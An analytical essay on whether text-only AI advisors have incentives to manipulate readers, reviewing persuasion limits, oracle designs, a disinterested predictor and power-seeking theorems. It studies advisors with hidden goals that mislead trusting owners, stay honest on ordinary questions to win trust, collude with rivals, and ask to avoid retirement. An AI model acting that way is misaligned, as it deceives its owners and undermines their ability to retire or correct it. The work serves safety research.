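In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. Before seeing any evidence, the judge believes each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty (the judge's prior). The judge convicts if the chance is at least 50% after any investigation, so the judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict 30% of defendants after one that always revealed the truth.

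The prosecutor can get more convictions with a less accurate investigation. Suppose that, among 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of those 60 people are guilty, so the judge is only just willing to convict them, and the conviction rate is 0.6.

No investigation can raise the conviction rate above 60%. The judge's belief in guilt after seeing the evidence must equal the prior of 0.3 when averaged across cases. If the judge expected the evidence to raise or lower their belief on average, they should have adjusted it already. If the judge convicts in a share *q* of cases, their belief is at least 0.5 in those cases and at least 0 in the others. So 0.5*q* can't exceed 0.3, and *q* can't exceed 0.6. A judge who required a 0.9 chance of guilt would convict at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of defendants.

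A conviction rate of 0.6 is twice the share of defendants who are guilty, so the limit still allows a lot of harm to innocent people. But the judge does no worse by listening, since they decide 70 of the 100 cases correctly, as they would if they acquitted everyone. More generally, when a reader who updates correctly makes a single decision, persuasion may deprive them of all the benefit of the evidence, but on average it can't leave them worse off, by their own standards, than if they had ignored the evidence.

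### What changes with a trusted advisor used daily

Crawford and Sobel's limit depends on the owner knowing what the advisor wants. An owner who thinks the advisor has no interests of its own will take exact figures at face value. The advisor can then add 10 or 25 machines to its figure and get nearly all of the extra machines, except when the figure would pass 100. The owner therefore doesn't discount the advice at all when the advisor has a hidden goal, which is the case that matters most here.

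The prosecutor's limit fails in a similar way if the judge is wrong about the investigation. If the judge thinks it is perfect when it actually incriminates everybody, the judge will convict all 100 defendants, 70 of them innocent. An AI advisor doesn't have to choose and report evidence in a known way, though developers can test whether it does by asking it the same questions repeatedly.

Repeated use gives people some protection that a single decision doesn't. For example, a judge who believes the investigation is perfect expects it to incriminate 30% of defendants. The chance that it would incriminate ten in a row is about one in 170,000, so the judge should soon become suspicious. An advisor that constantly misleads people will have trouble hiding it if those people know roughly what to expect.

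An advisor that misleads people only once is harder to catch than one that does so often. A reader who checks 999 ordinary answers and finds nothing wrong can reasonably conclude that the advisor misleads them on fewer than about 0.3% of ordinary questions. This is reassuring about the next important question only if the advisor treats important questions the same way. If it doesn't, its honest answers have mainly led the reader to trust it.

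People also make mistakes when they update their beliefs. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 0.3 chance of being true, then sees an AI's report that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The reader should raise the chance to about 0.46. If a colleague who consulted the same AI then repeats the report, and the reader counts it as a second independent source, the reader will raise the chance to about 0.63. A reader who acts on claims with more than a 0.5 chance of being true would now act, despite having no new evidence.

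Finally, both limits apply to one reader making one decision. Advice about which managers to keep affects who will be around to question later advice. The driver in Oberman's example may have gained from the directions on every trip and still lost the ability to find the way alone. When a whole city uses the same route planner, its answers together shape the traffic, but each driver can judge only their own route, so the drivers' separate choices provide little control over the traffic.

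### Whether rival advisors help

A second advisor can partly undo the reader's loss. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, if the defence can accurately investigate the 60 incriminated defendants, it will clear the 30 innocent ones. The conviction rate then falls to 0.3, so the prosecutor gains nothing from the misleading investigation.

A rival can discourage an advisor without being nearly this good. The engineers in the factory example would accept the misleading design 80% of the time. If a rival exposes more than one in six of the cases they would have missed, the advisor's chance of success drops below two thirds, and it does better with the honest design. The rival can be much less capable than the advisor, because finding a flaw in a design is often easier than producing the design. But the engineers must be able to tell real flaws from false accusations, because a rival may have reason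 to make false accusations too.

Rushing doubts that rival AIs will reliably expose each other. AIs with different goals might still collude, or might never see each other's advice. Even if one presented evidence that another had lied, the politician might ignore it or switch to trusting the accuser. Rushing has more hope for decision procedures built around disagreement, such as AI debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge.

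Rivals can also fail to expose each other without any agreement to do so. A competing AI has an obvious reason to point out that a factory design ties the owner to another company's advisor, but much less reason to point out that the factory could run without an AI advisor. The owner should therefore also ask an engineer who doesn't use one.

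## The case that the advisor's training matters more than its interface

In every example so far, the factory advisor already had a long-range goal, and the owner's main protection was to doubt what it wrote. Some researchers would rather keep such a goal from forming. They argue that an AI tends to learn goals that raise its score in training, so what the score depends on matters more than whether the AI writes messages or runs machines. An advisor has a *stake* if its score, in training or in use, depends on what happens after someone reads its answer. On this view, an advisor that can only write text may still have a reason to influence its readers if it has a stake, but has none otherwise.

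### Tracing the path from message to score

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use a diagram to check whether an AI could have an incentive to influence its user. The diagram has nodes for the AI's decision, its score, and the things in between, such as the user's opinions. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. The AI can have an incentive to influence the user only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision, through the user, to its score.

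Everitt and colleagues define an AI's incentive to influence its user with a thought experiment. The AI sends its best message, but the user's opinions turn out as if it had sent a different one, while everything else stays the same. If this swap would change the expected score, the message affects the score partly by influencing the user. They proved that the swap never makes a difference unless a causal path runs from the message through the user's opinions to the score. With such a path, the swap makes a difference for at least some probabilities and scores, so a path shows that the incentive is possible but not how strong it is.

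The main example is a program that recommends posts and scores a point for each click. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks on 4 in 10 gardening posts and 3 in 10 angry political posts. After a week of political posts, the user is angrier and clicks on 6 in 10 of them. If the program shows ten posts a week for two weeks, gardening earns 8 clicks and politics earns 9, because the first week of political posts changes the user.

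Everitt and colleagues suggest scoring the program on the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. Gardening still earns 8 points, but politics now earns only 6. Angry posts would still change the user's opinions, but the changed opinions no longer affect the score. The program can still raise its score by choosing posts that the user likes, since those get more predicted clicks.

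This works only if the separate model predicts what the original user would do. If developers train it on people who have already seen a week of angry posts, it will predict 6 clicks for the second week, and politics will again get the higher total, 9 clicks to 8. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post alone.

The same test applies to the factory advisor. If its developers reward it for high ratings from the engineers, the path runs through the engineers. If they reward it when a design passes an automatic simulation, the path avoids the engineers, unless the engineers adjust the simulation in response to what the advisor writes. The test works only if the developers get the diagram right, and it doesn't cover side effects, such as the driver's growing dependence on directions.

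### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke, whose pessimistic model gave the oracle an output that leads to its release, also proposed a way to make that output worthless to it. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns points only for answers that nobody reads:

1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces a number.
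2. With a small probability, an *erasure* occurs. The system hides the number from everyone, waits for the actual profit, and scores the oracle by how close it came.
3. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a score of zero, and only then do people read the number.

The oracle's answer affects its score only when the answer is erased before anyone reads it. When someone does read the answer, the score is already final, so the oracle gains nothing by persuading the reader to release it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams this design with two versions of the world, one with a reader and one without, and only the version without a reader affects the score.

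The oracle's score is −(F − o)², where F is the actual profit and o is the oracle's answer. During an erasure, the expected score is −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)², where E[F] is the expected profit if nobody reads the answer and Var(F) measures how unpredictable the profit is. The oracle can't change either quantity, so it does best by answering E[F].

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When people read the forecast, a company earned 70% of that profit plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero in rounds when the forecast was erased, but not in rounds when people read it. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, the best answer under the scoring rule is 6, but announcing it raises the profit to 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5 would come true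 after people read it.

For warnings, this gap is an advantage. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted outcome. A forecast of a fire in the battery factory is most useful if it describes what would happen if nobody read it, because the owner can then read it and fix the wiring. The paper also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the oracle's planning model, so people can still read every real answer.

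The original design works only for questions that an automatic system can score without being open to manipulation itself. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, someone must test the treatment whenever an erasure hides the answer. The doctors cannot put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict what will happen once people have read the second one's answer.

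### Shortening the list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can still influence events through the people who read its answers, and they score it on what happens next. But it must choose from a short list of answers that they consider safe. In the most extreme version, it can only answer yes or no.

The score must cover only the next answer, since an oracle with a longer horizon could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles can cause the same problem. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. If they can't score the first half before seeing the second, each oracle can supply part of a dangerous message.

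An oracle that must choose from a short list can still make its own prediction come true. If investors ask which stock will rise most, the oracle can name one that will rise because they buy it on its advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. For advice on which research project to fund, they suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out than the random project.

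### Sealing the reader in with the AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a setup in which the AI can write freely to a human operator, but the operator cannot reach the outside world until the AI's reward is final. The operator and the computer are in a sealed room. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the AI gets zero reward for any remaining steps, and the episode ends before the door opens. The AI chooses its messages to maximise its reward in the current episode alone.

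The operator may later act on the AI's suggestions outside, but this can't change the rewards for that episode. Like the factory advisor with γ = 0.2, the AI has no incentive to pursue benefits that come too late. Resetting a chat assistant after each session is a much looser version of this idea, because the user leaves the conversation and acts while the assistant is still in use.

Cohen and colleagues warn that a favourable diagram doesn't guarantee that the AI will behave well, because the AI plans with its own model of the world, which could be wrong. For example, it might believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's past experience fits this belief as well as the correct one. An AI with this belief could try to trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes the number.

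Cohen and colleagues' solution is to make the AI favour models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1. If β is one half, a model that needs ten more units starts with about a thousandth of the weight. They assume that an accurate model takes more memory if it connects the current rewards to events outside the room, and that the AI's set of possible models includes a correct one. Under these assumptions, they prove that as β approaches zero, the probability that the AI eventually stops planning with the dangerous kind of model approaches 1.

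The theorem shows only that this happens eventually, without specifying when, which is a serious limitation. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), which has the same result, offers only informal arguments about the AI's behaviour before then. The paper also calls the design "not practical", since the AI would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. In a set of standard AI tasks, successful programs used more memory in larger environments.

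The AI also still has a reason to influence the operator, who gives it rewards. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the AI has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference. They don't consider this dangerous, since people can find the mistakes and ask better questions next time. But if the operator takes a factory design out of the room, the engineers who build the factory still have to look for faults that the AI had no reason to correct.

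### A predictor with no stake in its answers

In 2025 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having preferences about it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the safety case for the Scientist AI's central part, a predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true.

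The predictor's developers train it on a fixed set of records. Some records state facts, such as measurements or mathematical proofs, but most report only that a particular person claimed something. If someone wrote that they would do anything to avoid being shut down, the predictor has to explain why a person would write that, and training doesn't reward it for writing such things itself. Training pushes its answers towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the records.

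The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that developers must not reward, rank or select a version of the predictor because of what its answers cause or would cause. This rules out rewarding it for good outcomes, and also deploying several saved versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came closest to what happened, since a forecast can come true because people acted on it. Developers can record what happened after people read an answer, but can use that record only as ordinary data for a later training run. The predictor is still allowed to forecast the effects of its own answers.

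The formal definition requires training to treat equally likely futures alike. For example, a marker on a line moves one step left or right each round, and if a predictor announces any probability between ¼ and ¾ that it will move right, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could therefore steer the marker through its choice of forecasts. If it treats left and right as mirror images, it must match any push to the right at position 3 with an equal push to the left at −3, so it can't steer the marker to position 5 from everywhere on the line. It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

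Their main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The predictor has a guardrail, which withholds an answer if the predictor expects that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if its use still raises that risk beyond a set limit. Bengio and colleagues group predictors by how far their answers are from the Bayesian posterior. They then define two quantities:

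- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts.
- C is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a group.

The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. If at most one in a billion predictors is dangerous at the start, and training multiplies that share by no more than a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short, because a limit that holds in every group also holds for their average. It is harder to show that C and R are small, and neither can be calculated directly. The theorem requires only that C be finite, and if C × R is more than 1, the theorem does not limit the probability.

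Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users by sending each of them 100 harmful messages. The predictor, acting as the chatbot's guardrail, would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of misjudging them all would be 10^−20,000. They offer this number only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a single learned tendency to underestimate this kind of harm could cause all 10,000 errors.

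The paper argues that C is also small, because training gives no reward that would favour dangerous predictors. This is plausible if the training follows the rule. The paper also assumes that the exact Bayesian posterior, with its guardrail, would be safe, and that nobody has chosen the data or the starting assumptions to steer its answers. It sets requirements for turning raw text into suitable records but has no finished method for doing so.

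The safety case covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, errors caused by limited data or computing power, attacks through specially written questions, and interactions among several predictors. They also exclude agents that use the predictor. A program could use it to find which of a thousand messages would be most likely to make the factory owner expand, and send that one. The program as a whole would then be trying to influence the owner, even though the predictor would have no preference about the answer.

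### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even a predictor that aims only for accuracy may have several accurate answers to choose from. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will also see the answer, which will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If the oracle announces 0.1, the chance of success becomes 0.1. The same is true of 0.8 and 0.9, but 0.8 is unstable because a slightly different forecast would lead further and further away from it.

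Suppose developers score the oracle by its squared error after people have read the answer. When a forecast p makes itself true, its expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 0.1 and 0.9 but 0.16 for 0.8. The score therefore favours the two more predictable futures equally, so any slight preference the oracle has picked up for success or failure could decide what happens to the company.

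One experiment suggests that an arbitrary prediction can become more accurate because people adapt to it. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly chose between taking one box and taking two while an AI predicted their choice. The AI's accuracy rose over time when it always predicted two boxes, but stayed about the same when it always predicted one. The choice comes from Newcomb's problem, in which the prediction also determines how much money is in one of the boxes, so the participants may have been responding to the money more than to the AI's authority.

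A counterfactual oracle would avoid the problem by telling the founder how likely success is if nobody reads the answer. Heitzig objects that she knew when she asked that she would read it, so the answer describes a situation she was never in. In his example, the chance of success with no forecast is 0.4. By his formula, announcing 0.4 lowers the chance to about 0.31, announcing 0.31 lowers it to about 0.23, and further corrections move the forecast towards 0.1.

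Heitzig lets answers affect people, since people consult oracles in order to act on the answers, but he wants to remove the oracle's choice among the forecasts that would come true. His oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The set must contain exactly the chances of success that could result if readers accepted the whole set or narrowed it to any part of it. In symbols, C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}, where C is the reported set and f(C′) is the chance of success when readers act on the part C′.

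Many sets may satisfy this condition, but Heitzig proves that there is always a smallest one, which the oracle reports. The search for it starts with the chance of success when the oracle gives no answer. It then adds the chances that would result from announcing any combination of the values found so far, and repeats this until the set stops changing. This rule determines the answer, so the oracle has no choice in what it reports.

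In the start-up example, the smallest set lies between 0.1 and 0.4. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9, because reactions that start at 0.4 never get past 0.8. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling forecast covers the whole range from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives the founder very little information. The designers still have to choose which variant the oracle will use, but they choose once and in public. The oracle must also predict how people would react to answers it has never given, and Heitzig leaves open how to train it to do this.

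Bengio and colleagues instead let the program around the predictor choose among self-fulfilling forecasts using written rules that auditors can check. For example, the program could pick the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. This is easier to use because the founder gets one number, but it openly makes the system favour some futures over others.

### Goals that nobody rewarded

Training can produce an AI that aims to influence people even when its score gives it no reason to. The causal-path test applies to the best possible policy for a given score, but training only finds a network that scores well. That network may have learned a different goal that happened to produce good scores. For example, an advisor rewarded only for passing simulations might learn from the engineers' writing that successful factories grow, and come to favour growth for its own sake.

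Bengio and colleagues would not start their predictor from an existing language model, because they think that training an AI to imitate human text plausibly teaches it human drives such as self-preservation. So adding a counterfactual score to one of today's chat models might not remove goals the model had already learned. They argue that if their own predictor had unrewarded goals, it could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, which would be rare and would worsen its training score. But they concede that a hidden goal could still steer the answers that matter for safety while the predictor gives coherent explanations.

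A counterfactual oracle offers some protection here too, because it can't tell in advance whether an answer will be erased, so it risks a bad score if it lies to influence a reader. But if one answer in a thousand is erased, a single important lie has a 99.9% chance of reaching a reader unscored. The sealed room offers less protection against an AI that has learned to care about later events, since it could hide something in a design and wait for the operator to carry it out.

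Of the interface restrictions, limiting the advisor to a short list of answers holds up best. An advisor that can only answer yes or no has few ways to pursue a bad goal, wherever the goal came from. This protection comes from the interface, so it counts against the view that training is what matters. Developers who aren't sure what their training has produced have good reason to restrict the interface as well.

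Researchers can also test for some unwanted goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, then asking which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. The researchers would then repeat the test, but tell the model that people will ignore its answer. If it predicts simpler experiments only when told that people will follow its answer, it may be choosing futures that are easy to predict. The test would miss an advisor whose goal is a larger factory, regardless of how predictable the world is.

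### What the factory owner would give up

Each way of removing the stake also removes some of the advisor's usefulness. If the owner wants a new factory:

- A counterfactual oracle could forecast the price of batteries, but it couldn't easily design the plant. If nobody reads a design, nobody builds it, and there is nothing to score.
- A low-bandwidth oracle could choose among 32 designs that engineers had already written. To score its choice fairly, the owner might have to build a second factory for comparison.
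- The sealed AI could write a complete design, but its training would reward only the qualities that the operator could judge before opening the door.
- The predictor could estimate how likely a design is to meet its targets, but someone else would have to write the design.

The last arrangement is the most practical, and an owner in a hurry would soon automate it with a program that generates thousands of designs and keeps the one the predictor rates highest. This would create two problems that the predictor's safety case doesn't cover. The program would search for designs by their expected results, as an agent does. It would also tend to find designs that the predictor overrates, because those get high ratings too.

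Companies also have commercial reasons to reward advisors for their effects on people. Customers pay for advice that works out well or that they enjoy reading, and many developers train chat assistants on users' ratings, so an assistant's score depends on how users react. Even if no training run uses such feedback, a company that keeps whichever version its customers like best is selecting advisors by their effects on people.

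### Where the three views part

The three views disagree about four questions that none of these designs settles:

- *Incentive.* Do most goals still favour gaining power when an AI's only actions are messages?
- *Reliance.* Does an advisor do better by making people depend on it, even if its advice is less useful for a while?
- *Reach of persuasion.* How far can text move people to act against their own interests?
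- *What training instils.* Do advisors learn to care about what happens after people read their answers, even when nothing in training rewards it?

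## Whether power-seeking theorems hold when the only actions are messages

Researchers have proved that, in many environments and for most goals, the best strategy for an AI is to keep its options open and avoid being switched off. The proofs are about agents whose actions change the world directly, so they apply to an advisor only if people respond to its messages in the right way.

### Counting goals

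Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give an exact formula for their average-based measure of power. For a state *s*, it is:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in *s*, V* is the total discounted reward the agent gets by following the best policy from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into a reward per round, so it stays finite for very patient agents.

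Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. An agent stuck in one final state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can choose between two final states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards, and with three final states its POWER is 3/4. One action is more power-seeking than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

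POWER is an average over reward functions, so if all of them rewarded only being switched off, being switched off would have the most POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to different states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if, in every such family, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy the opposite.

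Their main results depend on symmetry. Suppose an agent can go left or right, and can't later switch sides. Each side offers a set of possible futures, where a future records how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. The right side contains a copy of the left side if swapping the labels of some states turns every future on the left into a future on the right. In that case, going right is optimal for most reward functions, whatever the discount factor. The proof takes any reward function that favours going left and swaps its rewards in the same way, which produces one that favours going right. Different reward functions remain different after the swap, so at most half of the reward functions in a family can favour going left.

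Exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues also prove a version for agents that care only about their average reward in the very long run. This version compares only the situations in which an agent could settle permanently. It implies that, for any given final state, most reward functions make it best to end up somewhere else. Models often represent shutdown as a single final state, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In the game Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best not to walk into the nearest ghost, even if they have nothing to do with the usual score.

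The theorems assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. Also, the option with more POWER isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues give an example where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the second move is best under two thirds of reward functions. Under those reward functions, gaining more power is a detour, just as asking for more influence would be a detour for an advisor whose reader is already about to take the action that the advisor's reward function favors.

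### Imperfect and trained systems

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, because real AIs are rarely optimal. It covers any procedure whose choice depends on an adjustable setting, such as the reward function used in training. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if, for every setting that makes it choose from the first set, some permutation of that setting makes it choose from the second. If there are *n* such permutations for each setting, and they all produce different allowed settings, then at least *n* times as many settings favour the second set as the first.

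If Pac-Man can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, and values these outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, he chooses to die. Swapping the value of dying with that of either fruit makes him stay alive, so every assignment of values that favours death has two counterparts that favour survival. A procedure that chose death whatever the values would not be retargetable, and the theorem would not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to find a way out of the first room. DQN, an early training method, never learned to leave that room, so changing the reward could not make it do so. A method that explores the game well can learn to fetch a key in one room or a sword in another, depending on which earns more reward.

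An advisor's retargetability also depends on its reader. If the factory owner ignores everything the advisor writes, changing its reward can change its words but not what happens to the factory. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish retargeting an AI's actions from retargeting final outcomes, and consider the first less worrying. This distinction matters for advisors because there are vastly more possible messages than things a reader might do. An advisor that scored sentences without regard to their effects would rarely pick "you can retire me now" because there are so many other sentences, but this would not be evidence that it was trying to stay in service.

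Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens after training has ruled out many goals. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions for which the AI's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training gives the AI one goal from this set at random.

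The trained AI then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It is rewarded only once for shutting down, but carrying on can lead to states that it can revisit for repeated rewards. If the AI is patient enough, a goal can make shutdown the best option only if it gives shutdown a higher reward than any of these states. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these states therefore produces a goal that favours carrying on. The new goal fits the training data equally well, because neither of the swapped states came up in training. With *n* suitable states to swap with, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training data favour carrying on, which is at least half for one state and 90% for nine.

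The proof also requires a finite world, rewards that are never negative, and no way back from the new situation to any situation seen in training. The last condition fits poorly when the owner keeps the advisor running, because the next day it would probably get the same kinds of questions it answered in training. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this case. The condition would fit better if the owner were considering letting the advisor run the plant directly, which could lead to situations unlike any in its training.

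### Adding the reader

A response model gives the probability h(a | s, m) that a person who reads message *m* in state *s* takes action *a*. That action then leads to the next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Adding up over everything the person might do gives the effect of the message:

P(s′ | s, m) = Σₐ h(a | s, m) P(s′ | s, a)

If the owner grants half of all requests to keep the advisor in service, for example, the message "please keep me" is an action that works half the time. The result is another Markov decision process, with messages as its actions. The theorems hold in it whenever it has the required symmetries, which depends on how people respond to messages.

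Oberman uses a simple response model in which the person follows the advice with probability ε, the compliance rate, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If ε is 1 and the advisor can recommend anything the person could do, it can bring about every future that an agent acting in the person's place could. The theorems then apply to the advisor as they would to that agent.

If ε is 0, all messages have the same transition probabilities, which makes them what Turner and colleagues call equivalent actions. Each message is therefore optimal for every reward function, and none is more power-seeking than another. The theorems remain true, but we can't use them to predict what the advisor will write. The advisor's POWER is the average value of what the reader was going to do anyway, and even an advisor with strong long-range goals would have no reason to prefer a manipulative message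 to an honest one.

For most readers, the compliance rate is in between and varies from one suggestion to another. It also depends on their mood, memories and trust in the advisor, so the state has to include all three. An advisor can't see these directly, but Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. That assumption is doubtful even for a robot in a building, and more doubtful for an advisor that has to guess what its reader is thinking.

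### An example: asking to stay in service

The following example does not come from any of these papers. The factory owner plans to retire the advisor, which would lead to one outcome. If the owner keeps the advisor in service instead, three other outcomes are possible, and the advisor can recommend any of them. The advisor's goal gives each of the four outcomes an independent value that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

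If the owner would follow any recommendation after the extension, the advisor prefers extension unless retirement is the best of the four outcomes. It therefore prefers extension for three quarters of all value assignments.

Now suppose the owner follows the recommendation with probability ε and otherwise always chooses the same default outcome, whose value is *a*. If *b* and *c* are the values of the other two, extension is worth:

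ε × max(a, b, c) + (1 − ε) × a

The best of three random values averages 3/4 and a single value averages 1/2, so extension is worth 1/2 + ε/4 on average. This is also the share of value assignments for which extension is better than retirement, because the value of retirement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so its chance of being below any number *x* in that range is *x*. The share is 70% at ε = 0.8, 55% at ε = 0.2, and 50% if the owner never follows advice after the extension.

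The owner may also refuse the request. If the owner grants it with probability *q*, the advisor's expected gain from asking is *q* times the difference in value between extension and retirement. A lower *q* makes the gain smaller but can't turn it into a loss. An advisor that prefers extension should therefore ask even if the chance of success is one in a hundred, as long as asking has no downside.

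Asking for the extension usually has a downside, because it may make the owner suspicious or take the place of a more useful answer. Suppose the owner would follow every recommendation after the extension, but making the request lowers the advisor's reward by 0.1 whether or not it succeeds. Asking is then worthwhile when q(M − r) > 0.1, where *M* is the highest of the three extension values and *r* is the value of retirement. This is equivalent to M − r > t, where t = 0.1/q.

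For a given value *m* of *M* above *t*, the chance that *r* is less than m − t is m − t. The highest of three random values has the probability density 3m², so the share of value assignments that favour asking is:

∫ₜ¹ (m − t) 3m² dm = 3/4 − t + t⁴/4

| Chance that the owner grants the request | Cost divided by that chance (t) | Share of value assignments that favour asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | about 0.65 |
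| 0.5 | 0.2 | about 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | about 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |

If the chance that the owner agrees is below about 0.4, keeping quiet is better for the advisor under most value assignments. In this example, therefore, the freedom to refuse protects the owner only when asking has some downside for the advisor.

The share of value assignments that favour asking for an extension also depends on whether the owner follows advice afterwards. If the owner grants every request but then ignores all further advice, a penalty of 0.1 for asking reduces the share from 50% to about 40%. If messages have no effect on the owner at all, even on the decision to extend, no value assignment favours asking when there is any penalty for it.

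### How an unpredictable reader breaks the symmetry

The share 1/2 + ε/4 depends on the values being independent and evenly spread. The theorems are more general, because they hold for every family of permuted rewards. In the example, four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. With full compliance, 18 of these assignments favour extension, whatever the values are.

Partial compliance weakens this guarantee. If the owner follows the advice half the time after the extension, and the four values are 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, only 12 of the 24 assignments favour extension. The number can't fall below half, because swapping the values of retirement and the default outcome turns any assignment that favours retirement into one that favours extension. So the theorem still holds, but extension has lost its guaranteed three-to-one advantage and is no longer guaranteed any advantage.

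The guarantee disappears if the owner's default is less predictable. Suppose that, when the owner doesn't follow the advice, they toss a coin to choose between two of the three outcomes. The average over random values is still 1/2 + ε/4. But consider an advisor for which one outcome is worthless and the other three are equally good, so there are four ways to assign the values:

- If retirement is the worthless outcome, the advisor prefers extension.
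- If either of the coin-toss outcomes is worthless, it prefers retirement, which avoids the risk.
- If the remaining outcome is worthless, it is indifferent.

Two assignments favour retirement and one favours extension. Retirement leads to one certain outcome, but after the extension the advisor can make an outcome certain only if the owner always follows its advice. Without full compliance, the futures after the extension contain no copy of retirement, and the theorem no longer applies. If only one outcome is valuable and the rest are worthless, three of the four assignments favour extension as long as the owner sometimes follows advice. The result now depends on what kinds of goals advisors have, and the theorems were meant to hold without that knowledge.

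Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their symmetry condition hard to satisfy. People are a likely source of this randomness. An engineer might accept nearly any advice about wiring, refuse most advice about hiring, and ask a colleague about the rest, so swapping two outcomes would usually change the probabilities.

The proofs face a different problem when the owner knows the advisor's goal. They vary the AI's goal and hold everything else fixed. This makes sense for a robot pushing a door, since the door moves the same way whatever the robot's goal is. But an owner who knows the advisor's goal may respond differently to the same words depending on that goal. Suppose the owner always recognises the advisor's goal and extends its service only if the advisor likes one particular outcome best of the three. Then asking helps the advisor only if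 it also prefers that outcome to retirement, which is true for a quarter of the value assignments instead of three quarters.

This problem disappears if the owner can't tell what the advisor wants, because the owner then responds to the same words in the same way whatever the advisor's goal is. Swapping goals is therefore most reasonable for an advisor that hides its goal well.

### Whether power is worth having in general

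In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney defends part of the idea that power is useful for most goals but doubts that the idea predicts much. Tarsney uses decision trees in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. The response of a reader who grants half of all requests can be modeled as chance branches. An agent's power is the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome.

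If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to prefer the first. If one position improves on every lottery in the other, whichever outcomes the agent likes, then an agent with any preferences at all will almost certainly choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney also considers positions that offer more only after the outcomes are relabelled. An agent with randomly chosen goals is at least as likely to choose such a position as the alternative, but not always more likely.

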